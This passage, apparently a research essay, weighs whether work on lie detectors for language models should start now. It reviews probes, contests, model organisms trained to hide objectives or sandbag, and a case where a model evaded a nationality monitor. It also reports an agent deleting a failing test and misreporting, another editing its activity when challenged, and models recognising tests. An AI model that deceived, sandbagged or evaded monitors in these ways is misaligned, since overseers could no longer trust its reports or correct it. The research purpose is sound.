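Cotton-Barratt warned that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change his results. Under the weak hope, where a detector is one audit tool among many, each improvement helps a little, and a curve that rises steeply at the start seems reasonable. Under the strong hope, a detector is little use until it can support claims with 95% confidence. If reaching that standard takes many more years of work, an extra year before an early deadline may add almost nothing, and m_S could be smaller than m_L.

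Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used a curve of this kind to study when donors should spend their money. The chance of success follows an S-shape, so preparation adds little at first, then a lot, then little again. They found that saving for a late deadline is occasionally better even when an early one is more likely, but only under particular conditions, including a low chance of success now and steep gains within reach in the next few decades. In most of their scenarios, donors should have been spending 5% to 35% of their capital a year, but were spending at most 3%.

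### How long detectors have taken so far

*q* depends partly on how long the delayed work would take, because longer work is more likely to be unfinished when it is needed. The history of two well-known detectors gives a rough idea of how long that work takes.

In September 2023, Pacchiardi and colleagues published a lie detector that uses follow-up questions. They trained it only on lies that GPT-3.5 told on instruction, then applied it unchanged to other models, to models fine-tuned to lie, and to models that lied while playing a salesperson. It worked on all of them, which the team hadn't expected and couldn't fully explain. They didn't test it on lies that emerge as a by-product of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. According to Cooney and colleagues, Pacchiardi's team also didn't find an effective way to set the threshold for raising an alarm.

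Seventeen months later, in February 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*. They trained an activation probe on pairs of prompts, one calling for honesty and the other for deception, and reported that it caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues corrected the probe's detection rate to 73.2% in June 2026, another 16 months later.

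The error was in how the published code set the threshold. The probe scores each token (a word or part of a word), and a reply's score is the average of its token scores. To get a 1% false positive rate, researchers should average the scores within each calibration reply, then set the threshold so that only 1% of those averages exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the score that 1% of the tokens exceeded. This produces a threshold for single tokens, and long replies influence it more than short ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce the reported result only by copying this step. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the detection rate varied a lot with small changes, such as which layer the probe reads.

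The correction greatly changes what a developer could have concluded. If an auditor starts from even odds that a denial is a lie and the detector doesn't flag it, the chance of a lie falls to about 4% on the reported figures, which meets the standard of the strong hope, but only to about 21% on the corrected ones. Both figures come from a single test of role-played deception, so even the original result couldn't have justified that much confidence about other kinds of lie. A developer who relied on the probe in 2025 might not have learned of the mistake for more than a year.

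Researchers have found errors in the test material too. One common test uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge and counts some wrong answers as lies. Cooney and colleagues checked the questions with an AI model and some manual spot-checks, and estimated that roughly a third might have faulty answers. On those questions, the test can count a model's true answer as a lie.

The work is also unfinished. Cooney and colleagues retested the 2023 method on two recent models. Its median balanced accuracy was 0.85 on prompted lies but 0.50, or chance, on versions of those models trained to lie. Before a detector could support strong claims, they want researchers to run contests in which one team trains models to lie and another tries to catch them. The first team would have to show that its models believe the opposite of what they say. Researchers would also need to check that models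 don't make their lies easier to catch when they recognise a test, and that the contests are at least as demanding as the training of a frontier model. Cooney and colleagues expect this to take several rounds and don't know whether the result will be good enough.

That is a case of serial depth, because nobody can design the second round until they have seen the results of the first. Ord was less certain about serial depth than about his other considerations, and the business examples he knew of suggested a lead time of a couple of years at most. Lie-detection research has already taken 33 months to get from the first of these papers to the correction of the second.

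Publication dates are a crude measure of how long work has to take. The field is small, and finding the threshold error may have taken only a few weeks once somebody tried to reproduce the result. With more people checking each other's work, the 16-month gap could have been much shorter. But 33 months has not been enough to produce a detector that meets the strong hope, so at the field's pace so far, that work takes at least that long. It seems safer to plan for a year or more between a promising result and a score that other people have checked.

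### What a pause can buy

A developer could plan to pause and do this research when a dangerous model is close. But developers' pauses so far have been much shorter than a year. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in summer 2026 after a hack involving Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it reported in late July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

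In November 2026, Anthropic announced a six-week delay that no incident had prompted. The company moved its next model's pretraining, the long initial stage of training, from November to January, and Amodei said it would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Lie-detection research has taken 33 months so far, about 24 times as long as the delay.

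The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by even less time, because Anthropic's other research continues. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay postpones them by a median of only two to three days. The group considers this a slight underestimate.

Anthropic's other new measure may do more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that continuing this while AI progress accelerated would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which by the same estimates would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a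 half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) reached similar results for superintelligence, with a delay of 37 days from a 14-day wait and 126 days from a 60-day one. They used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so the agreement isn't independent evidence. The delays are small because researchers carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

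All of these fall short of what Amodei has said would help. In an earlier essay, which Gould and Bostock quote, he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. That would be long enough to build at least one more generation of detectors and check its results. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

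Outsiders also can't easily check how much a company has slowed down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the commentary newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that only Anthropic knows the original start date and will know the new one. It adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of "more than a month". One reader commenting on a LessWrong forum post, StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining other models and would use the time for later stages of their training. Nobody there had evidence of this, and a false statement to investors would carry legal risk.

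METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports. With faster improvement, models will change more in the year after a detector is built, which lowers *a*. But the detector is also likely to be needed sooner, which raises *q*.

Six weeks can still be useful to a developer that already has working methods. The developer could run an existing detector on a new model, investigate what it flags, or add honesty examples to the training data. It is much less likely to invent a detector, have others find its flaws, and fix them in that time.

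In their study of spending, Cook and Corlouer examined a similar situation, which they call a fire alarm. It is a period shortly before advanced AI arrives when donors know it is coming and can spend what they have left. With their chosen inputs, a six-month alarm improved the outcome by 36% and a one-year alarm by 56%, compared with having none. The alarm also raised the best rate of spending beforehand, though they may have expected donors to hold money back for it.

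## Do weaker models lie in a way worth studying?

Starting early is worthwhile only if today's models can supply what the research needs. The best technical reason to wait is that weaker models may not produce many statements that researchers can confirm are lies, and testing a detector requires such statements.

Labeling errors distort a lie detector's score. Suppose a test counts 100 statements as lies, but the model believes 30 of them. A perfect detector would flag only the other 70, so it would appear to miss 30 lies. A worse detector that responds to something all 100 statements have in common, such as a prompt asking the model to play a character, would score 100%.

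Smith and colleagues found labels of this sort in the MASK benchmark, which Ren's team built to measure honesty under pressure. In one case, a model working for a church admits that the staff know about a rodent problem, then invents reassuring details about where the rodents are. MASK counts the reply as honest because it checks only whether the model lied about what the staff know.

Smith's team think a shortage of good test cases is the main bottleneck in research on AI deception. They especially want cases of strategic deception, because developers can measure other kinds, such as flattery, and reduce them with ordinary training.

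### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson introduced in 1986 for animals to explain what they are looking for. The lowest level is passive deception. For example, a stick insect fools predators through its body shape and can't stop doing so.

Conditioned deception is the next level up, where an animal reacts to its surroundings by instinct or habit. A dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then runs out to play. It may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner thinks.

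Complex or tactical deception is at the top, and it means acting to influence what someone else believes. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to think she has the better hand and fold. If she expected him to call, she would play differently.

A language model can easily reach the middle level without reaching the top. For example, researchers can fine-tune one to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. Such a model has learned a response to a name and probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

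The same doubt applies to "sleeper agents", models that researchers train to misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic built probes from contrasting answers to generic questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?". The probes could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, across several models and triggers. Anthropic left open whether they would also work on deception that arose naturally. If sleeper agents only react to the trigger, without planning, the result may be weak evidence about models that do plan.

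We can test whether the dog is acting from habit by varying what the owner seems to believe. If it keeps whining at a plainly sceptical owner, habit is the likely explanation. Researchers can test a model in a similar way by changing the prompt so that the listener knows more or would react differently, then checking whether the false statement changes too.

It can take a lot of work to tell whether a model is deceiving on purpose. Smith's team discuss a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which makes the decisions. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have planned this, or it may have picked up a habit of harsher wording without knowing why. The team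 guess that it was a habit, because the training was so narrow, but they don't think anyone can tell without further investigation.

### Role-play and changed beliefs

Developers train chatbots to be honest assistants, so researchers who want to study lies often put the model in a story. In one MASK test, the model is a secret service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. Only the agent knows there has been a breach, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro said that it was, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. It may have been writing a scene for a reader who knew it was fiction, which wouldn't be lying.

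Smith and colleagues asked four Google models whether they would expect to see prompts like those in MASK in real use. The larger, newer models generally found most of the MASK prompts unconvincing, and every model except Gemma rated most groups of them as much less plausible than prompts from real developers. When asked to guess the prompt writer's job, Gemini 2.5 Pro very often answered AI safety researcher. The questions may have raised suspicions that the model wouldn't otherwise have had. But if more capable models recognize invented scenarios more easily, those scenarios will become worse test cases the longer researchers wait.

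A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith's team used a system prompt (instructions given before a conversation) to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under questioning. It returned to its usual identity only after extensive interrogation with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like those people use to bypass safeguards. But when the system prompt told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped once the user said it could stop role-playing. A researcher who labels "I am Qwen" a lie because Gemini says otherwise in other contexts may be counting a sincere mistake as dishonesty.

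### One wrong answer and its explanations

An early version of a test called Harm Pressure, since revised, raises most of these doubts. The researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question about viruses and checks that it picks the right letter. The researcher then asks again, adding that the right answer will let the user build a biological weapon, that a wrong one will make the project fail, and that the model must reply with a single letter. If the model now picks a wrong letter, the test counts it as deceptive. The design is clever because the model's training not to help with weapons already gives it a motive to lie.

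When Smith and colleagues gave the question to Gemma 3 27B, it often picked a wrong letter and then kept writing. In one reply, it explained that its answer was a deliberate attempt to disrupt the user's plan, which someone who wanted to fool the user wouldn't reveal. The team think the wrong letter was probably a compromise between refusing and obeying the instruction to give one letter. But they also consider that Gemma may have been trying to deceive the user and couldn't suppress its usual disclaimer, in which case a larger model might be able to.

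To test whether this was strategic deception, a researcher could remove the single-letter instruction and see whether Gemma simply refuses. The researcher could also tell Gemma that the user will compare its answer with a textbook. If Gemma stopped giving wrong answers when they couldn't fool anyone, that would be some evidence of strategy.

Wang and colleagues built their own version with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which often refused such questions, so they forced each answer to begin with an opening bracket. They counted a wrong letter as a lie because Claude chose the right one when the question didn't imply harm. In a smaller model, Claude Haiku 3.5, they found an internal feature that tracked the correct multiple-choice answer, and a detector built on it made no mistakes in this test. So the model apparently represents the right letter while writing the wrong one, which is good evidence of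 a lie in Wang's sense, since that doesn't require intent to deceive.

### Five workarounds

As a first workaround, Smith and colleagues consider looking for statements the model knows are false, regardless of intent, as Wang's team did. These are much easier to produce than strategic deception. A detector for them could also help expose a model that had so far deceived only with misleading truths, since an auditor could ask follow-up questions and check the answers for lies. However, researchers still have to know what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that its answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Role-play also remains a problem, because it isn't obvious that a line of fiction should count as false.

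Researchers can also take labels from the chain of thought. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, the label is rarely in doubt. Smith's team consider this sound for the models of late 2025, which struggled to carry out complicated deception without writing out their reasoning. But a researcher who relies on it will label all silent deception as honest, and can't distinguish a detector of deception from one that only detects talk of deception. Future models may also do more of their reasoning silently or in code, so this method may work better now than it will later.

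The third workaround is to train model organisms. Ordinary fine-tuning changes what a model does and may only teach it a reflex. Synthetic document fine-tuning tries to change what the model believes by training it on thousands of invented articles, textbooks and reports that treat a false claim as fact. If the model comes to believe the claim, researchers know one of its beliefs and can train it to say the opposite. They still have to confirm that the belief took hold, and they can't just ask the model if they have also trained it to hide the belief. It helps to choose beliefs that affect behaviour, such as a belief about the user's sex that shows in the model's French grammar. Cooney and colleagues found that existing model organisms often did not hold the beliefs they were supposedly lying about.

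Researchers can also collect cases from real use, especially from agents, whose actions may contradict their words. If an agent deletes a failing test and then reports that it fixed the bug, its actions show that the report is false. But real cases have many possible explanations. Training can reward a model for sounding convincing, so a false report may come from habit rather than a plan to deceive. In November 2025, Smith's team thought it quite possible that models didn't yet deceive strategically in natural settings.

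That is harder to maintain after AISI's July 2026 incident, in which an agent that had invented several people edited its earlier activity once someone challenged it. We would expect the poker player, but not the dog, to adjust a false story to suit a sceptic. But the agent may not have known at first that its targets were real, so role-play could still explain part of what it did.

The last workaround is to hope that a detector trained on simple lies also works on complicated ones. Smith's team don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody could demonstrate it without confirmed cases of strategic lying, and that a developer would want a demonstration before delaying a release because of an alarm. Results on other unfamiliar cases are discouraging. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on lies from open-source models,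 and the detectors barely beat simple prompting on such cases.

In an appendix, Smith and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require labeling which statements are lies. Two equally capable models play a game in which lying helps, so each should win about half the time. If one player gets a lie detector and starts winning more often, the detector is working. The researchers would have to make sure that the detector wasn't just learning which roles tend to lie. They also found that current models might struggle to lie in such games without private notes, and any opponent who could read those notes would spot the lies.

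### Measuring what a model believes

Four of the five workarounds require finding out what a model believes. Wang and colleagues, who received comments on drafts from Smith and Chughtai, are fairly optimistic that this is possible for clear factual statements. They accept that a model can have different beliefs in different contexts, with neither being the "real" one, but argue that their own tests mostly avoid this problem because the statements are clear and the contradictory belief is easy to establish. They still call lie-detection research "fraught" and weren't always confident of their own labels. They found it easier to make progress on training models to be honest.

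Their definition also avoids part of the argument about reflexes. If a model generally knows that Paris is the capital of France but says Toronto in a moment of confusion, they still count that as a lie. Researchers therefore don't have to show that the model was thinking of the truth when it answered, though the detector may have to prompt the model to think of it.

The simplest way to measure a belief is to ask the model repeatedly when it has no reason to lie, as Ren's team and von Klinski and colleagues did. Von Klinski's team then judge the model's statements against those answers, whatever character it is playing. This gives clear labels for role-play, but only by defining those answers as the model's beliefs. It doesn't establish what the model believes while it is playing the part.

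Stronger evidence comes from what the model does with the information. Wang and colleagues trained a version of Claude to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny knowing about them. It then followed encrypted instructions that it hadn't seen in training. It could evidently read them, so its denials contradicted what it knew.

The evidence was less clear for another of their models, which they trained to do mathematics badly unless the prompt contained a password. When the password is missing, the model might know that its answers are wrong, or it might believe them. The team showed it its own solutions, still without the password, and asked whether they contained false statements. Its judgements had an AUROC of 0.87. They also had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user objected to 77% of the wrong solutions, but also to 40% of the correct ones. Wang's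 team consider this significant but not conclusive evidence that the model knew its answers were wrong.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, developed a more thorough method. They implanted 24 false claims, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and tested how deeply the model believed them. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They looked for three signs of belief:

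- **Generality.** The model uses the claim in related tasks. It might set the temperature when writing code for a smart oven, or allow for hotter ovens when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness.** The model keeps to the claim when the researchers say that its training included something false and ask it to reason from first principles, or when a second model argues against it for four turns.
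- **Internal representation.** A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements classifies the claim as true.

When the researchers put a claim in the prompt, the model used it in many related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. When they implanted the claim with synthetic documents, the model usually kept to it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent. The method can therefore often separate a model that is going along with a claim from one that has adopted it, which is the distinction researchers need for a case like Gemini and Qwen.

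Tests of whether a model believes a falsehood it was taught don't always give a clear answer. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on synthetic documents saying that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it. Internal evidence could also conflict with behaviour. Ordinary truth probes classified most of the false claims supplied in a prompt as true, although the model readily gave them up. The team also trained probes to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements, and these caught all but the most plausible falsehoods. They caution that such a probe may have detected some quirk of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief.

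A model's beliefs about its own goals, which developers would most like to check, are even harder to determine. Wang's team tested a model that others had trained to pursue a hidden objective and deny it. The team thinks the model was aware of the objective in some sense, but doesn't know in how much detail, so it can't say what score a perfect detector would get.

Smith and colleagues suggest a reason for these difficulties. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they attribute a belief to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour. We can often infer what an agent believes if we know what it wants and see what it does. It is fairly safe to assume that animals want food and safety, but nobody is sure what a language model wants, if anything, so its desires and beliefs are both unknown. A chatbot also only talks, so when two of its statements conflict, there is often no separate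 action to show which one it believed.

Even a belief that predicts behaviour well may not correspond to anything a probe can find. Angelou and Smith (2025), in *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, borrow an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges and libraries, then asks where the university is. The university is the way those parts are organised, and deception could be similar. A chess program that searches through possible moves "knows" that one move is better than another, but no single component holds that knowledge.

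Levinstein and Herrmann had also raised conceptual doubts in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, published in *Philosophical Studies*. Von Klinski and colleagues say their experiments support some of the concerns of both Smith's team and Levinstein and Herrmann, because many of the probes they tested tracked something that only correlated with truth in the training examples. A high score on one set of lies is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found a model's beliefs, though models may still have beliefs to detect.

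### What more capable models would change

More capable models should make some of this easier. They do more work as agents, so researchers will have more actions to compare with the models' statements. They may be able to keep up a lie in a game without private notes, or leave out the disclaimer that gave Gemma away. Synthetic documents also seem to implant beliefs more effectively in larger models, according to Slocum and colleagues, so larger models would make better model organisms.

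Some evidence suggests that the lying models available in 2025 were too easy to catch. Wang and colleagues found that models could often identify their own lies when asked in a separate conversation, with an average AUROC of 0.82, even though three of the five had been trained to lie or conceal something. Apparently, the models didn't automatically keep their stories consistent across conversations. But the team hadn't tried hard to produce models that could, so researchers might get harder cases through better training, without waiting for better models.

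Other difficulties may grow as models become more capable. Invented scenarios will probably convince them less, and their chain of thought may become a less reliable way to label lies. Researchers who want to use either method should collect their data soon.

The conceptual doubts don't depend much on capability. A more capable model might play a secret agent better, but that wouldn't settle whether a false line in a story counts as a lie, or how to treat a belief that changes with the prompt. Existing models are good enough for the two case studies that Smith and colleagues suggest starting with, one of a belief that stays the same across contexts and one of a belief that unexpectedly changes.

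Angelou and Smith propose dividing strategic deception into the abilities a model needs for it, such as modelling the world, itself and its user, pursuing a goal over a long time and hiding its reasoning. Current models probably have most of these to some degree, so researchers can look for each one inside a model before they have confirmed that any model schemes. They point out that building a detector from the internal states of scheming models would mean waiting for something "already quite bad".

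The shortage of confirmed cases is therefore a good reason to delay claims that a detector catches strategic deception, but not to delay work on measuring what models believe. When a powerful model appears to scheme, researchers will have to rule out a reflex, role-play and a sincere mistake before they can use the case to test anything. If they haven't learned to do that on weaker models, they won't be able to tell which of the new cases are strategic deception.

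## Do lies become easier or harder to detect as models improve?

A more capable model may represent the truth more clearly internally, which would make its lies easier to detect, but it may also be better at hiding them. Someone who favours waiting could hope that, on balance, detection will become easier on its own.

In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues tested how lie detection changes with capability across open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They believe their study is the first to do this. Their detectors did better on stronger models when a prompt told the models to lie, but most of the detectors failed when models lied because of their training.

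### Model organisms that may not be lying

The team first checked whether other researchers' published model organisms could serve as test cases. They surveyed seven open-weight families and concluded that none came with the evidence of belief that the strong hope requires.

The creators of three families had checked only the models' behaviour. For example, a model that does badly unless the prompt contains a password clearly has an ability it doesn't always use, but it may not know that it is holding back. One team that built sandbagging models for an auditing exercise wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

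The evidence for three more families was better but still didn't rule out a reflex. Researchers trained one model to give hints about a secret word that never appeared in its training text. The hints pointed to the right word, but the model may have learned which hints to give without representing the word itself.

The best evidence came from the "gender secret" family of models, which its creators had tested on questions where the user's sex matters but nobody asks about it. However, in new tests of this kind by Cooney's team, a model trained to treat its user as a woman assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

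Many of these model organisms also started from Llama 3.3 70B, which gave unreliable answers about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version 22 yes-or-no questions about its goals and training, and it falsely confessed to four things, including having a hidden objective. They then questioned a version that other researchers had trained to pursue a real hidden objective. It answered yes when asked if it had a "hidden objective", no when asked about a "secret objective", and yes when asked about a secret objective to take over the world. If a detector fails on a model like this, nobody can tell whether the detector is bad or the model lacks accurate information about its own goals.

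The labels on Llama's apparent lies were doubtful too. On the hazardous-knowledge questions with the unreliable answer key, an AI checker disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The set that Wang and colleagues used appeared much more reliable, with one label flagged as wrong and 15 questions flagged as possibly ambiguous.

This is a reason to wait, because some of the earlier research used a model that was too weak for the purpose. But good enough models already exist. Two newer Qwen models, with 27 billion parameters each, falsely confessed on at most 2.5% of questions about four particular habits, compared with 17.5% to 20% for Llama. Both are far from dangerous, and a university group can run them.

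### Thirteen models with a secret

Cooney and colleagues built their own model organisms by training each of seven hidden behaviours into both of those Qwen models. They dropped one of the resulting 14 because it didn't lie consistently, which left 13. One of the behaviours is giving uncritical praise to users who seem to be Anthropic researchers. Another is inventing academic citations in answers about AI safety, and a third is making deliberate mistakes in mathematics, but only if the question is in English.

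To make each one, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and how to deny it. Claude generated about 2,000 questions, and Qwen answered them with the instructions in its context, writing out its reasoning. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the transcripts. The researchers then removed the instructions from the transcripts and fine-tuned Qwen on them, so that it would behave the same way without being told to.

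When the gender secret model translates into French, it reasons that the user is female and so it should write "allée" and "contente". When she asks about her sex, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and then denies it. Nothing in the reply alone suggests a lie, but anyone who reads the reasoning can label it as one with some confidence.

However, the training transcripts included the reasoning, so the models might have learned to recite a belief they don't hold. To check, the team gave them new tasks in which the user's sex matters but isn't mentioned directly. Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases and Qwen 3.6 in 78%, compared with 49% for an earlier model organism of the same type. The mathematics models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions, which included a hedge-fund interview puzzle with the calculation hidden in words. The team didn't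 expect 100%, since a model can often answer such questions reasonably without using the belief.

### Lies on instruction

For prompted lies, Cooney and colleagues used trivia questions that each model answered correctly when it had no reason to lie. They asked each question twice, once with a prompt that encouraged honesty and once with a prompt that induced lying through pressure, role-play or a direct order. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The final test had about 5,000 replies.

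They compared four detectors:

- **The follow-up classifier** adapts the unrelated-questions method of Pacchiardi and colleagues.
- **The Apollo probe** is the activation probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose published detection rate Cooney's team had to correct.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe**, or DYL, is their own, and reads the activations as the model answers whether it lied.
- **The chain-of-thought judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply but not the prompt that told it to lie.

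They trained the first three separately for each model and set the thresholds so that 1% of replies to ordinary requests would be flagged.

Across 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors tended to do better on models that ranked higher on a general index of ability. The rank correlations ran from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that a detector's scores ranked the models exactly as the index did. The Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.79 on the nine lowest-ranked models and 0.87 on the eleven highest.

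The trend is loose, with plenty of exceptions. DYL scored 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the highest-ranked model, and 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 4B, which has half its index score. The judge's scores improve partly because several of the weakest models are older ones that don't write out their reasoning, which leaves the judge little to read. It scored between 0.52 and 0.60 on those models and above 0.9 on most of the others.

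Cooney and colleagues think models probably represent whether they are being honest, and that this representation becomes more accessible as models become more capable. Stronger models may also simply be better at following an instruction to lie. That would make the test easier, but the results would be weak evidence about lies that nobody asked for.

This half of the study gives some support to waiting. If detection improves with capability, a team that spends a year perfecting a probe on a tiny model may be working on a harder problem than the one that matters, and a poor score on that model is no reason to give up on the method. But no detector is good enough yet. On GLM 5.1, one of the strongest models in the study, the best detector that doesn't read the reasoning reached 0.91. Finding the trend also required testing weak models as well as strong ones.

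### Lies from training

On the 13 trained model organisms, the three detectors that don't read the reasoning did much worse. The table gives their median scores.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| DYL probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up classifier | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

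If false alarms had stayed at the intended 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean catching about 5% of lies, and 0.65 about 31%. The AUROC figures are better because the Apollo probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, even though few lies can have reached a threshold chosen on ordinary requests. Some of the failure is therefore due to calibration, which may be easier to fix than a missing signal. Even with the best threshold, though, a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would fall far short of what a safety case needs.

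Training isn't the only possible cause of the lower scores, because denying a secret is a different kind of lie from giving a false trivia answer. To test the two explanations separately, the researchers gave a Qwen model without the fine-tuning the gender secret as an instruction. The Apollo probe and the follow-up classifier still scored at or near chance, so they can't detect this kind of lie whether it comes from training or an instruction. DYL scored 0.85, so its drop on the trained version does seem to come from the fine-tuning.

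The chain-of-thought judge scored 0.82 on the trained lies, lower than its 0.95 and 0.97 on trivia lies from the two original Qwen models but far higher than the other detectors. However, the test favours the judge because the team discarded every transcript in which the reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. This would exclude any model whose reasoning didn't reveal the belief.

The underlying problem is circular, and Cooney and colleagues don't know how to escape it fully. To prove that a model is lying, researchers have to show that it believes something other than what it says, which is already a kind of lie detection. Every test set of verified lies therefore leaves out the lies that no method can yet detect, and those may be the ones that matter most.

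The second half of the study is evidence against waiting, though not decisive evidence. All 13 model organisms come from two closely related models of the same size, so nobody knows whether detection of trained lies also improves with capability. But the failure to detect these lies doesn't seem to come from the models being weak, since the same Qwen models gave good results on prompted trivia lies. The remedies that Cooney and colleagues suggest, such as training detectors on many different model organisms and reading more than one layer, don't require a stronger model.

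A refinement that helps only lie detectors may be a poorer use of effort than building better model organisms, which would help people test many auditing methods. Someone could accept the whole case for starting early and still spend the time on auditing in general.

### A contest won by reading

In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric held Aletheia's Quest, a month-long contest to find better lie detectors, with a $50,000 prize pool. The research group EleutherAI, which led for most of the month, published an account of the contest that year. Nineteen teams submitted detectors for three families of open-weight models with 27 to 120 billion parameters, including versions fine-tuned to lie in various styles, one of which would insist that Somalia is a type of pasta.

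In one track, teams could use the conversation, put further questions to the suspect model, and consult a small trusted judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. In the other, they could also use the suspect model's internal states. The organisers labelled lies much as Ren's team did, by comparing statements with the answers the model gave when it was not under pressure.

EleutherAI's best method relied mostly on a judge model and hardly used internal states. The judge first answers the question itself, without seeing the suspect's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a plain list of factual claims, without hedging or jokes. Finally, it decides twice whether the reply is honest or deceptive, with the order of the two options swapped to cancel any preference for the first. This reached a mean AUROC of 0.926, although the judge was much smaller than any of the suspects. Adding evidence from internal states raised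 the score only to 0.945.

The organisers' three baseline probes averaged between 0.57 and 0.64. One was a version of DYL, which scored 0.85 on one set of lies from Qwen but 0.34 on the same set from Gemma, where it tended to score honest replies higher than lies. EleutherAI later ran five probes across 28 varied sets of examples. Every probe did very well on at least one set but scored honest examples significantly higher than lies on at least one other.

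A team called SAIN Groningen overtook EleutherAI on the public leaderboard on the last day, with about 0.95 in the first track and 0.97 in the second. The final placings depended on hidden test data, and the organisers hadn't announced them when EleutherAI wrote its account.

A weak judge caught lies from much larger models, but EleutherAI's follow-up experiment suggests why this may not last. The researchers paired 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B could answer, and 60 that it couldn't, with the same apology for not knowing. The apology was a lie only in the first group, so its wording gave no clue to which replies were lies. Three judges still told the groups apart with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Simply checking whether Qwen 3.5 9B could answer the question did better, at about 0.82.

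The judge was apparently using its own knowledge as a guide to Gemma's. Language models learn from much of the same text, so a fact that one knows is probably familiar to the other. This works well for capital cities, but it can't work when the suspect knows something the judge doesn't, such as a flaw in new research code that only the suspect has noticed. EleutherAI expects methods like its own to become less effective as models improve, and doesn't see how a judge weaker than the suspect could detect lies about matters of judgement.

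A stronger judge would help. In the first week of the competition, one team scored a balanced accuracy of 0.90, compared with EleutherAI's 0.71, but the organisers later disqualified that team for using a better judge than the rules allowed. So a developer may be able to detect lies well if it has a trusted model close in ability to the one it suspects. Detection is harder when the suspected model is the most capable one.

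EleutherAI also thinks the contest missed some important kinds of deception. An agent that works for days on a project can mislead people by leaving things out of its report, without making any false claim that a judge could check.

### Models that recognise tests

A lie detector's test score is a guide to its performance in real use only if the model lies the same way in both settings. That becomes less likely if the model can tell it is being tested.

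Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. When AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release, the model considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon noted in its written reasoning that the evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model can consider whether it is being tested without changing its behaviour. Anthropic's stricter measure counts a case only if evidence from inside the model connects the awareness to something the model chose to do. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Cheema (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 met that standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how the awareness changed the model's behaviour,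 or even in which direction.

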